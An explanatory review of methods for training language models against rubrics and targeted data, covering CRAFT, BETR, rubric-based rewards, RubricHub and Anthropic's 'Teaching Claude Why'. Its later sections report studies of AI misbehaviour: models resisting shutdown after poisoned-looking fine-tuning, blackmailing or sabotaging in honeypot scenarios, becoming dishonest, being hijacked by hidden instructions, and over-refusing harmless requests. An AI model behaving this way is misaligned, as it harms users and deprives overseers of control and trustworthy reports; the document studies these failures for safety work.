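Training on CRAFT's examples gave Qwen3-8B its best finance average but much lower scores on two benchmarks. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, it scored 12.7 with CRAFT's examples, 21.8 with random ones and 21.0 with EvalTree's. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, the scores were 36.5, 48.8 and 46.5. The average was still highest with CRAFT's examples because the model did much better at classifying the sentiment of financial text, the stance of central-bank statements and topics in corporate sustainability.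 A bank that wanted the model to read company filings would have been better off with the random examples. The other three models did best on TAT-QA with CRAFT's data, so the method doesn't seem to be bad for calculation in general. CRAFT had the highest score in 19 of 24 comparisons on individual finance benchmarks, but in only 11 of 28 in law.

It is unclear how many of these differences would reappear if the models were retrained. Gupta and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset and calculated their error bands by sampling each model's answers several times, so the bands don't include variation between training runs. The fixed-level comparison gives some indication of how large that variation might be. CRAFT's legal average for Qwen3-4B was 50.4 in that comparison but 53.0 in the main results. This 2.6-point gap is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree in the same row.

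Gupta and colleagues also don't report how the four models scored before training, so the results can rank the three kinds of data but can't show that any improved a model. On American bar exam questions, Gemma-3-4B scored between 15.8% and 24.2%, depending on the training data. Guessing among four options would average 25%. Something other than a lack of legal knowledge, such as trouble with the answer format, presumably lowered the model's scores, but we can't tell whether training caused the problem without the untuned model's score.

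Nobody reran PRBench either, which would have tested more directly whether the models now met the criteria they had failed. It remains an assumption that they do. The experiment does give moderate evidence that sorting failures by criterion picks more useful topics than sorting them by question, at least for small models in finance.

*EvalTree* fills some of these gaps by reporting the starting models' scores, repeating the comparison with five random seeds, and comparing targeted examples with examples written from a general description of the benchmark. On MATH (competition problems) and DS-1000 (data-science programming tasks), the examples aimed at EvalTree's weak groups produced the largest gains, slightly larger than those from training on questions taken from the benchmark itself. But the diagnostic and test questions, though different, came from the same benchmark, and the model that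 wrote the new examples saw five of the diagnostic questions each time. This is training on the test task, so the gains are good evidence that targeting works within a benchmark, but weaker evidence that it helps on other tasks.

### Selecting text that resembles the test

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can improve a skill, but it is a poor way to teach broad knowledge. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages. Developers discard most of the collection beforehand, and they often choose a filter by comparing the benchmark scores of models trained on the filtered text.

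*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, makes that indirect process explicit. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, chooses web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions:

1. Take a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the collection, and convert each document and each benchmark question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
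2. Have each question rank the documents by similarity, and give each document the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, then run it over the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

Because step 2 uses the best rank, a page closely related to one question ranks above a page vaguely related to many. In a test of the scoring rule, rewarding the best match led to an average benchmark score of 62.2, compared with 58.2 for rewarding average similarity.

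The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes and measured the benefit as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same score with half the computation. On one web collection, BETR's multiplier was 1.8 over the best existing filter and 4.7 over unfiltered text. On a second, it was 2.5 and 2.8 over two existing filters and 4.7 over unfiltered text.

BETR used the benchmarks' training questions as targets, and the researchers removed from the first collection any passages that overlapped with the test questions. They couldn't do this reliably for the second collection, which contains 1.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text that a model had paraphrased, so the larger savings there are a little less certain. But removing the overlaps from the first collection lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, so copied questions probably explain little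 of the benefit.

The most informative experiment compares two choices of target. In the evaluation-aware setting, BETR selects text that resembles the ten standard benchmarks on which the researchers will test the model. In the evaluation-blind setting, it selects text that resembles 39 other benchmarks, and the standard ten serve as an independent test. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters trained on the first collection:

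| Basis for selecting the text | The ten standard benchmarks | The 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten (evaluation-aware) | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 (evaluation-blind) | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Best existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Choosing training text to suit the ten benchmarks raised the score on them by 1.7 points over the existing filter, but lowered the score on the other 39 by 2.1 points. Although the ten cover school science, common sense, general knowledge and language understanding, they became a worse measure of general ability once they were used to choose the training text. This can happen without any test questions leaking. A developer who looked only at the scores on those ten would have concluded that the evaluation-aware model was the best of the three.

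The evaluation-blind model roughly matched the existing filter on the ten benchmarks it hadn't targeted. This is still useful, because BETR didn't need the repeated benchmark trials that produced the existing filter. The blind model's 46.4 in the last column is not an independent result, because BETR had targeted all the available questions from those benchmarks, including the test questions.

Narrower targets produced much larger trade-offs. A smaller training run aimed only at HellaSwag, in which the model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25. Aiming at all ten benchmarks gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU. Scores on benchmarks outside the target set changed little when the number of targets went from one to five, but rose steadily as more were added.

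The best amount of filtering depends on the size of the training run. For the second collection, the researchers fitted the formula F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This gives 4% for 10²⁰ operations and about 22% for 10²³. Larger runs thus do better with more varied text, which may reduce the trade-off between the targeted tests and everything else.

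BETR suits some targets far better than others. Its multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 on a benchmark of easy school science questions but 1.8 on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Facts about science are concentrated in particular pages, while the ability to follow a pronoun comes from reading almost anything. Conduct is probably closer to the second case. The web has plenty of text about weak evidence but few conversations in which an assistant admits at the right moment that its evidence is weak, so training for that kind of criterion usually requires writing new examples. The BETR paper also didn't test whether the gains last through later fine-tuning.

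### Making preference pairs from a rubric

Both approaches so far train the model to imitate text. A rubric can also be used to produce pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimisation. This method compares how much each answer's probability has changed since training began, and adjusts the model to widen the gap in favour of the better one. The pairs usually come from people or from a judge that compares finished answers. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) instead has a teacher model write each answer to a specification based on the rubric.

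The teacher sees a rubric and a task, with an instruction to aim for a particular score. One of the rubrics rewards unconventional writing. Asked for a film review with an extremely high score, the teacher writes something fragmented and absurd, and asked for a low score it writes an ordinary review. It also condenses each combination of rubric and score into a brief instruction. The two reviews then make two training examples:

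| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write something fragmented and illogical | The absurd review | The ordinary review |
| Write clearly and conventionally | The ordinary review | The absurd review |

Each review is preferred once and rejected once, so the model can't do well by always favouring one style and has to attend to the instruction. The same design could help in the case of the man who hasn't told his wife about his diabetes. A hospital might want a warm reply for him and a terse one for the doctor who reads his file, and mirrored pairs would teach the model to tell the two situations apart.

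The method depends on the teacher being able to write answers at the requested level. Gallego had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers of two teachers out of 100. The teachers averaged 14.1 and 23.1 when told to aim low, 96.3 and 97.9 when told to aim extremely high, and 80.1 and 71.0 without a rubric.

Gallego used four rubrics and three target levels to build a dataset of 900 examples, then trained five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters on it. The study measured how often an answer's score fell in the requested band, which was up to 40 for low, above 92.5 for extremely high, and in between for moderate. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the rate rose from 60% to 83%, and the other four models also improved. The untrained models received the same instructions, so the improvement comes from the trained models following them better.

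However, the test used the same four rubrics and instructions as the training, and the judge scored the answers against those rubrics. It therefore shows that the models learned these particular settings, but not that they would follow an instruction based on a fifth rubric. The method also creates bad answers on purpose and rewards the model for producing them on request. This is harmless for writing style, but for a criterion such as "makes no false medical claim", it would teach the model to make false claims when asked. Gallego warns that people could misuse adjustable safety settings. For such criteria, a developer could keep only the half of each pair that prefers the safe answer.

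### Side effects of targeted data

Training data chosen to change one behaviour may also change others. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary fine-tuning material but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate dataset and had a judge score the model's answers to questions that might bring out the behaviour.

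They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours. One begins with answers about a dinner menu, how language models work and quiet places to visit in Japan. After a model was trained on it, a user told the model that a failing company would delete everything that weekend, "including you", and the model replied with a question about whether it could do anything to prevent this. Effects like this are usually faint. Only 6 of that model's 80 test answers showed any sign of resisting shutdown. The researchers were looking for such datasets, so the number they found shows that these datasets are easy to find, not that they are common in practice.

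In a follow-up experiment more relevant to targeted training, Ye and colleagues took 540 of their datasets, 30 for each of 18 behaviours, trained a fresh model on each and tested every model for all 18. They counted a behaviour as an effect only if it was more frequent than in the original model and its score was more than three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. Among the datasets that produced their intended behaviour, 96% also produced at least one other, and the average was four others.

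Three side effects appeared with more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown, agreeing with a user's delusions and urging faster AI development. Ye and colleagues suspect that the shutdown result arises because fine-tuning makes the model engage with questions it used to answer with stock disclaimers. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the model becoming less guarded in general, rather than from anything specific to the data. But even excluding those three behaviours, 84% of the datasets had at least one side effect.

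The purpose of these datasets is hidden, whereas a developer who writes examples for the criterion "says when the evidence is weak" will demonstrate the behaviour openly. Open demonstrations may have fewer side effects, or just different ones, and we can't tell which from this experiment. It does show that testing only the targeted behaviour can miss most of what the training changed.

The follow-up also shows that the results of a single training run can be unstable. When Ye and colleagues trained on the same datasets again, only 66% of the datasets produced their intended behaviour under the strict rule. These datasets were smaller than CRAFT's and had weaker effects, but the result is still a good reason to repeat the training before crediting a dataset with a gain of a point or two.

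Reading the examples beforehand is a weak safeguard. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to pick, from eight behaviours, one that a given dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is that high because most datasets cause several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but often by answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

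Something similar happened in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to Ye and colleagues, data meant to teach the model business skills made it more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after release. Anthropic left that training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that it was markedly more honest when carrying out tasks. Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, it was also somewhat easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading.

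In a simulation that gives a model $500 and a vending-machine business to run for a year, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort and $2,992 at maximum effort. Opus 4.7 had finished with $7,971 and $10,937, respectively. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi attributes the weaker results in adversarial situations to the missing business training. That is plausible, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one dataset. A developer who judged the business data by this test alone would have kept it.

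## Rewarding answers that meet the criteria

Reinforcement learning with a rubric does not require examples of good answers, because the model learns from the scores its own answers receive.

### One training step

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. For the patient who asks about a herbal remedy, one step would go like this:

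1. Sample: the model writes several different answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 16 per question, and Li and colleagues used 8 for RubricHub.
2. Judge: another model marks each criterion as met or missed in each answer.
3. Combine: the weights of the met criteria add up to a score for the answer.
4. Compare: each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
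5. Update: training makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much one step can change.

Suppose the rubric has two criteria, "states that the only trial was small" (+8) and "advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts" (+4), and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Small trial | See a doctor | Score | Advantage |
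|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | Met | Missed | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | Missed | Met | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | Missed | Missed | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Answer B becomes more likely, even though it never mentions a doctor, because its score is above the average. If the other three answers had met both criteria, answer B would have become less likely. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

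Partial credit matters because a model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time meets all 20 only 12% of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four answers in a group of four would score zero in about 60% of cases. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reports that scoring each criterion separately raised the share of training tasks with any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7% in one project on long tasks for AI agents.

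A criterion can also stop separating good answers from bad ones during training, once every answer meets it. For this reason, the method in *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric as the model improves.

Adding up points loses some information too. Under the rubric for the man with diabetes, a reply that only acknowledges his difficulty (+5) scores the same as one that only asks a question and suggests a next step (3 + 2). In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead treat the pattern of met criteria as evidence of the whole answer's quality, much as some exam boards score candidates. Their method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 points across four tests.

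### Imitation and reward models

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns every word of an example, including those irrelevant to the criterion. With a rubric reward, any wording that meets the criterion earns the points, so the model can find good answers that nobody has written. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, which is one reason to fine-tune first, as Li and colleagues did. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on HealthBench with reinforcement learning alone and 69.3 when they fine-tuned it beforehand.

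The older alternative is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and gives each new answer one overall score. It can pick up qualities nobody thought to write down, but also the annotators' mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing this in a reward model often means collecting new comparisons, whereas a developer using a rubric can add a line to it.

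A developer can also skip both the criteria and the reward model and ask a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10. This is the fairest comparison for a rubric, because both methods can use the same judge and differ only in whether it is given the criteria.

### Rubrics against overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Every run used the same starting model, algorithm and judge (OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini).

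The most detailed results come from a smaller experiment. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall rating, with nothing to compare against | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, with the reference answer in view | 31.7 |
| Machine-written criteria, made without the reference answer | 32.0 |
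| Physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
| Machine-written criteria, made from the reference answer | 35.9 |

Criteria added 8.1 points over the bare rating, but the reference answer added nearly as much without any criteria, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge something specific to check against. Turning the reference answer into criteria added another 4.2 points. Physicians' own answers don't score highly under HealthBench's rubrics either, so the low score for imitation is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

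In the best version of the method, the judge read all the criteria but still gave the whole answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging each criterion separately and adding up the weights, as in the five steps above, but this did less well overall. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than criteria written for each question. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing the judge specific criteria, but weaker evidence for adding up separate verdicts.

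Changing the details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. Removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised it from 37.2 to 38.8, removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. What appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in another, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

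### Why the kind of test matters

In the larger experiment, the best rubric method beat the bare rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Both figures are relative, so a 7% gain would take a model from 35% of the science questions right to about 37.5%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but in one way better evidence.

A model's reward can rise because its answers improve, or because it picks up habits that this judge and this kind of rubric happen to favour, such as covering every conceivable point. Training encourages both, because both increase the reward. Both will also raise the model's score on a test with the same judge and similar rubrics, even if all the questions are new. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and scored with an answer key, so habits that please the judge don't raise the score.

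On HealthBench, gpt-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. The test was partly independent because physicians had written its rubrics, but any preference peculiar to gpt-4o-mini would have affected both the training and the test scores. *MatrixReward* (2026) also uses one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to supply the reward and to mark all four benchmarks.

A multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure whether a model had become better at explaining a diagnosis, so a flat exam score doesn't prove that a gain under the rubric was meaningless. The science result has a weakness too, because Gunjal and colleagues chose training questions to match GPQA-Diamond's subject categories, which means the model was trained on the test task, at least by subject.

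### Checklists against other kinds of feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests criteria against more alternatives. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), starts with 130,000 requests from real users. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given answers of varying quality to each request and listed the ways they could fail, which produced a weighted checklist of yes/no questions.

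The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored both answers on every item, and programs helped check exact requirements such as the number of times a letter appears. The answer with the higher weighted average score became the preferred one in a pair for direct preference optimisation, the method Gallego used with mirrored film reviews. The model learned from a fixed set of pairs rather than from new groups of answers at each step.

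In one of the rival methods, the same large model gave each answer an overall score without a checklist. Another used Skywork, a leading reward model. The first three benchmarks below test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure how often the model's answers to general requests beat those of a GPT-4 model.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
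|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Overall score, same judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The model improved on all five benchmarks with the checklist, but got slightly worse on all five with the overall score. Part of the difference is due to the programs, which the overall score didn't use. But even without them, the model trained with the checklist scored 73.8 on FollowBench and kept more than half of the gain.

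In one example, a user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. When the judge used a checklist that included whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

The paper's title overstates the results, since Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Skywork was also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer, so skill at predicting preferences is an unreliable guide to how well a judge will train a model. Checklists also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on conversations when the model had no earlier instruction training. Starting from the raw Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning reached 55.8 on FollowBench and RLCF reached 51.7.

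Of the benchmarks, IFEval relies least on a judge's opinion, because programs check its answers. Its gain of 1.3 points is one of the smallest, and the reward included programs of that kind. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also reports improvements for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI had used explicit criteria as rewards before either of these experiments. Mu and colleagues wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests politely without also refusing harmless ones. They wrote short statements that a grader could mark as true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology", and rules about which combinations were ideal for each type of request. A formula combined them with an ordinary reward model:

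total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

The sum also included the probabilities that the answer as a whole was ideal, less good or unacceptable. Mu and colleagues chose the weights automatically so that ideal answers would outrank flawed ones. They needed only 518 answers labelled by people, which they used to improve the grader's instructions.

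To test the result, researchers rated answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content (%) | Avoided needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Human rankings for safety | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules gave the best balance, with an F1 score (which combines the two columns) of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human rankings. The helpfulness-only model scored 95.8, close enough that the difference could be chance. The model trained with rules had also seen example answers that followed them, but the rule-based reward had its own effect, since safety improved less when Mu and colleagues used the examples without it.

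The same study shows how much a measured gain can depend on the test. On unsafe requests from real users, a test built from the reward's own statements rated 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules, a gain of 26.7 points. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 85.7% and 95.2% safe, a gain of 9.5 points. The gains may differ partly because the two tests define "unsafe" differently.

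OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it moved from judging whether to refuse a request to judging what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content by severity and credits help, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubric rewards to the safety of AI agents, an area it calls underexplored.

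### RubricHub and the score that beat GPT-5

RubricHub, from January 2026, applied rubrics on a much larger scale. Li and colleagues collected about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Several strong models drafted criteria for each question, and a further step added harder criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. Medical and writing questions averaged more than 30 criteria each.

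GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each question for the filtering stage. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 60% of the available points, which left 30,000 examples for fine-tuning. They then ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five fields, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The trained model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against 67.2 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues used a published score for GPT-5 instead of testing it themselves, which makes the comparison less reliable. An even smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.1 to 65.1. Before training, it could presumably barely produce a usable reply, so much of the rise may have come from learning to hold a conversation at all.

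The larger model's 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because that benchmark has an answer key. It is also higher than the 51.1% that Qwen's own finished version of the model scored without extended reasoning. But the science and medical scores come from separately trained models, so the science result doesn't show that the medical score reflects real improvement.

Li and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, keeping the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replacing only the rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is strong evidence that the content of the rubrics influences training, though HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics and can't show how much of the difference a patient would notice.

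Including penalties in the reward made training slightly worse, with a HealthBench score of 63.2 compared with 66.2 when the reward used only positive criteria. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor accuracy in grading negative criteria. A developer who wants to penalise false medical claims should probably test the judge on that criterion before adding it to the reward.

### ComplexConstraints, from a company that sells the data

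Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, tested whether gains from training with rubrics would carry over to different tasks. They work for Surge AI, which has an interest in showing that expert-written rubrics are worth buying. Their dataset has a public benchmark of 75 prompts and a separate training set of 1,000. Each prompt is a single request with many conditions, such as one for a staff schedule, and comes with 10 to 40 criteria.

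The experts checked each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then confirming that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". The experts rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts, with the share of criteria met as the reward:

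| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back prompts from the training set | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF (following complex instructions) | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1 | 51.2 |

Surge AI treats the first row as the least informative because the held-back prompts share their authors, templates and judge with the training data. The other two rows are better tests, but AdvancedIF is less independent than the paper claims, since Surge AI's own account says the company helped Meta build it.

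The MultiChallenge result is the most persuasive of the three, because the benchmark tests conversations with several turns and all the training prompts were single requests. In one conversation, the user asks for answers of no more than three sentences, then eight turns later asks for complete instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in every run, and the trained model wrote three. Surge AI picked this example, but the score for retaining instructions also rose overall, from 23.6 to 45.7.

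However, MultiChallenge also uses a language model and rubrics to grade answers, so it changes the task more than the grading method. In a related Surge AI project, GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use and customer service after training with rubric rewards on simulated office work. Scores on these benchmarks depend more on what an agent does than on how its answer reads.

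The instruction-following gains are good evidence that the model learned something general. But they come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model on the same prompts with overall ratings, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the criteria and how much from practising on difficult, well-written prompts.

### Direction or only a higher score

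The best evidence that criteria direct training comes from three experiments that changed the criteria and little else: Gunjal and colleagues' comparison with overall ratings, the checklist comparison with the same judge, and Li and colleagues' swap of rubrics. They show that a developer can steer a model by changing what the judge looks for, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Mu and colleagues found that people who didn't know which model they were rating could see the change.

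RubricHub's lead over GPT-5 and the 15.5-point gain on ComplexConstraints' held-back prompts are much weaker evidence. On its own, each shows only that a score rose after training on something very similar to it. Such gains don't always carry over to other benchmarks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, another model trained with rubric rewards, improved on Arena-Hard but got worse at following exact instructions on IFEval and IFBench. Testing on Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed that decline.

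## How close the training data should come to the test

When a test reveals a fault in a model, a developer can write training examples that resemble the test, or examples that share only the principle behind it. Examples that resemble the test address the fault directly, but a better score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A better score is stronger evidence if the examples share only the principle, but such examples may not change the model at all.

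In the BETR experiments on knowledge, choosing web text to resemble ten benchmarks raised scores on those ten but lowered them on 39 others. The fullest account for conduct comes from Anthropic, which tried training data that resembled the same test to different degrees.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The test grew out of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that placed models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a model handles a company's email. It learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose. This is a honeypot scenario, a situation staged to see whether a model misbehaves when given the chance. Models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail.

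*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The first remedy was to train on scenarios with the same structure as the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%.

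In their second attempt, Kutasov and colleagues kept the scenarios and changed the answers. When generating the new answers, they added lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these lines before training the model on the answers.

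The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it thought more about why in the second. In one transcript from the first set, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing boats writes mostly about its goals and its rival's poor safety record, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In one from the second set, an assistant lists reasons why altering performance data would be wrong and plans to object openly to an unfair comparison. Training on the second kind of answer cut the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

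Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots themselves, but did not reduce it on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on this kind of data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, although it often recognised when it was being tested. In situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had other safety training. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

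### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the most successful dataset, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than the staff can, so the architect asks what the new limit should be. The assistant asks what went wrong in the earlier incident and suggests letting software take small, reversible steps on its own while people approve large ones, but it declines to name a number. Nobody threatens the assistant, and it has no opportunity to act.

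Anthropic produced these "difficult advice" conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into sections.
2. For each section, invent a situation in which a user needs help with a hard problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the draft, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to type.
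5. Generate an answer, with temporary instructions that encourage the model to follow the constitution.
6. Show the whole conversation to Claude along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to follow that section as closely as possible.

Just 3 million tokens of this material matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
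|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of the alignment assessment, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot datasets. This is the study's best evidence for using training data that differs from the test, since neither kind of data resembled the whole assessment.

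Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without step 6, which rewrites the answers, it was 19%, so almost all the benefit depended on that step.

That result complicates the case for distance. Without step 6, the advice data is the closest counterpart to the better honeypot data, because its answers were still written under helpful temporary instructions. It did much worse on the honeypot test, with 19% against 3%. The honeypot data had ten times as many tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that closeness helped and that careful rewriting made up for the distance. The honeypot answers apparently never went through the same rewriting. The experiment therefore shows that distant data can match close data if the answers are good enough, but it doesn't show that distance itself improves the score.

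The advice data was also less independent of the test than its subject matter suggests. Its designers first gave Claude a summary of the fault, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. They also compared many versions of the data on the same honeypots, so the best version's score partly reflects luck.

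A team at another company found the approach useful too. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an adaptation for Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained on single questions and answers in the style of difficult advice, then ran four safety tests that were unlike the training data in at least one respect:

- a long conversation in which the model plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions
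- tasks with tools, in which breaking a rule would improve the results
- scenarios like the one with Kyle, in which the model has a conflict with its employer
- a five-turn conversation with an auditor that adapts its pressure to the model's replies

The model improved on all four, in some cases only mildly, while its general abilities stayed about the same.

The same project shows that data far from the test can still carry unwanted habits. One early dataset taught the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to do this constantly, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Google DeepMind now has a model read batches of examples, list recurring patterns and count them across the dataset. This check found emotional validation in more than a fifth of the training answers. When Google DeepMind removed those examples, the share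 of the trained model's answers that opened with emotional validation fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test hardly moved, so a developer who watched only the safety scores would have missed the habit.

### How much the reasons matter

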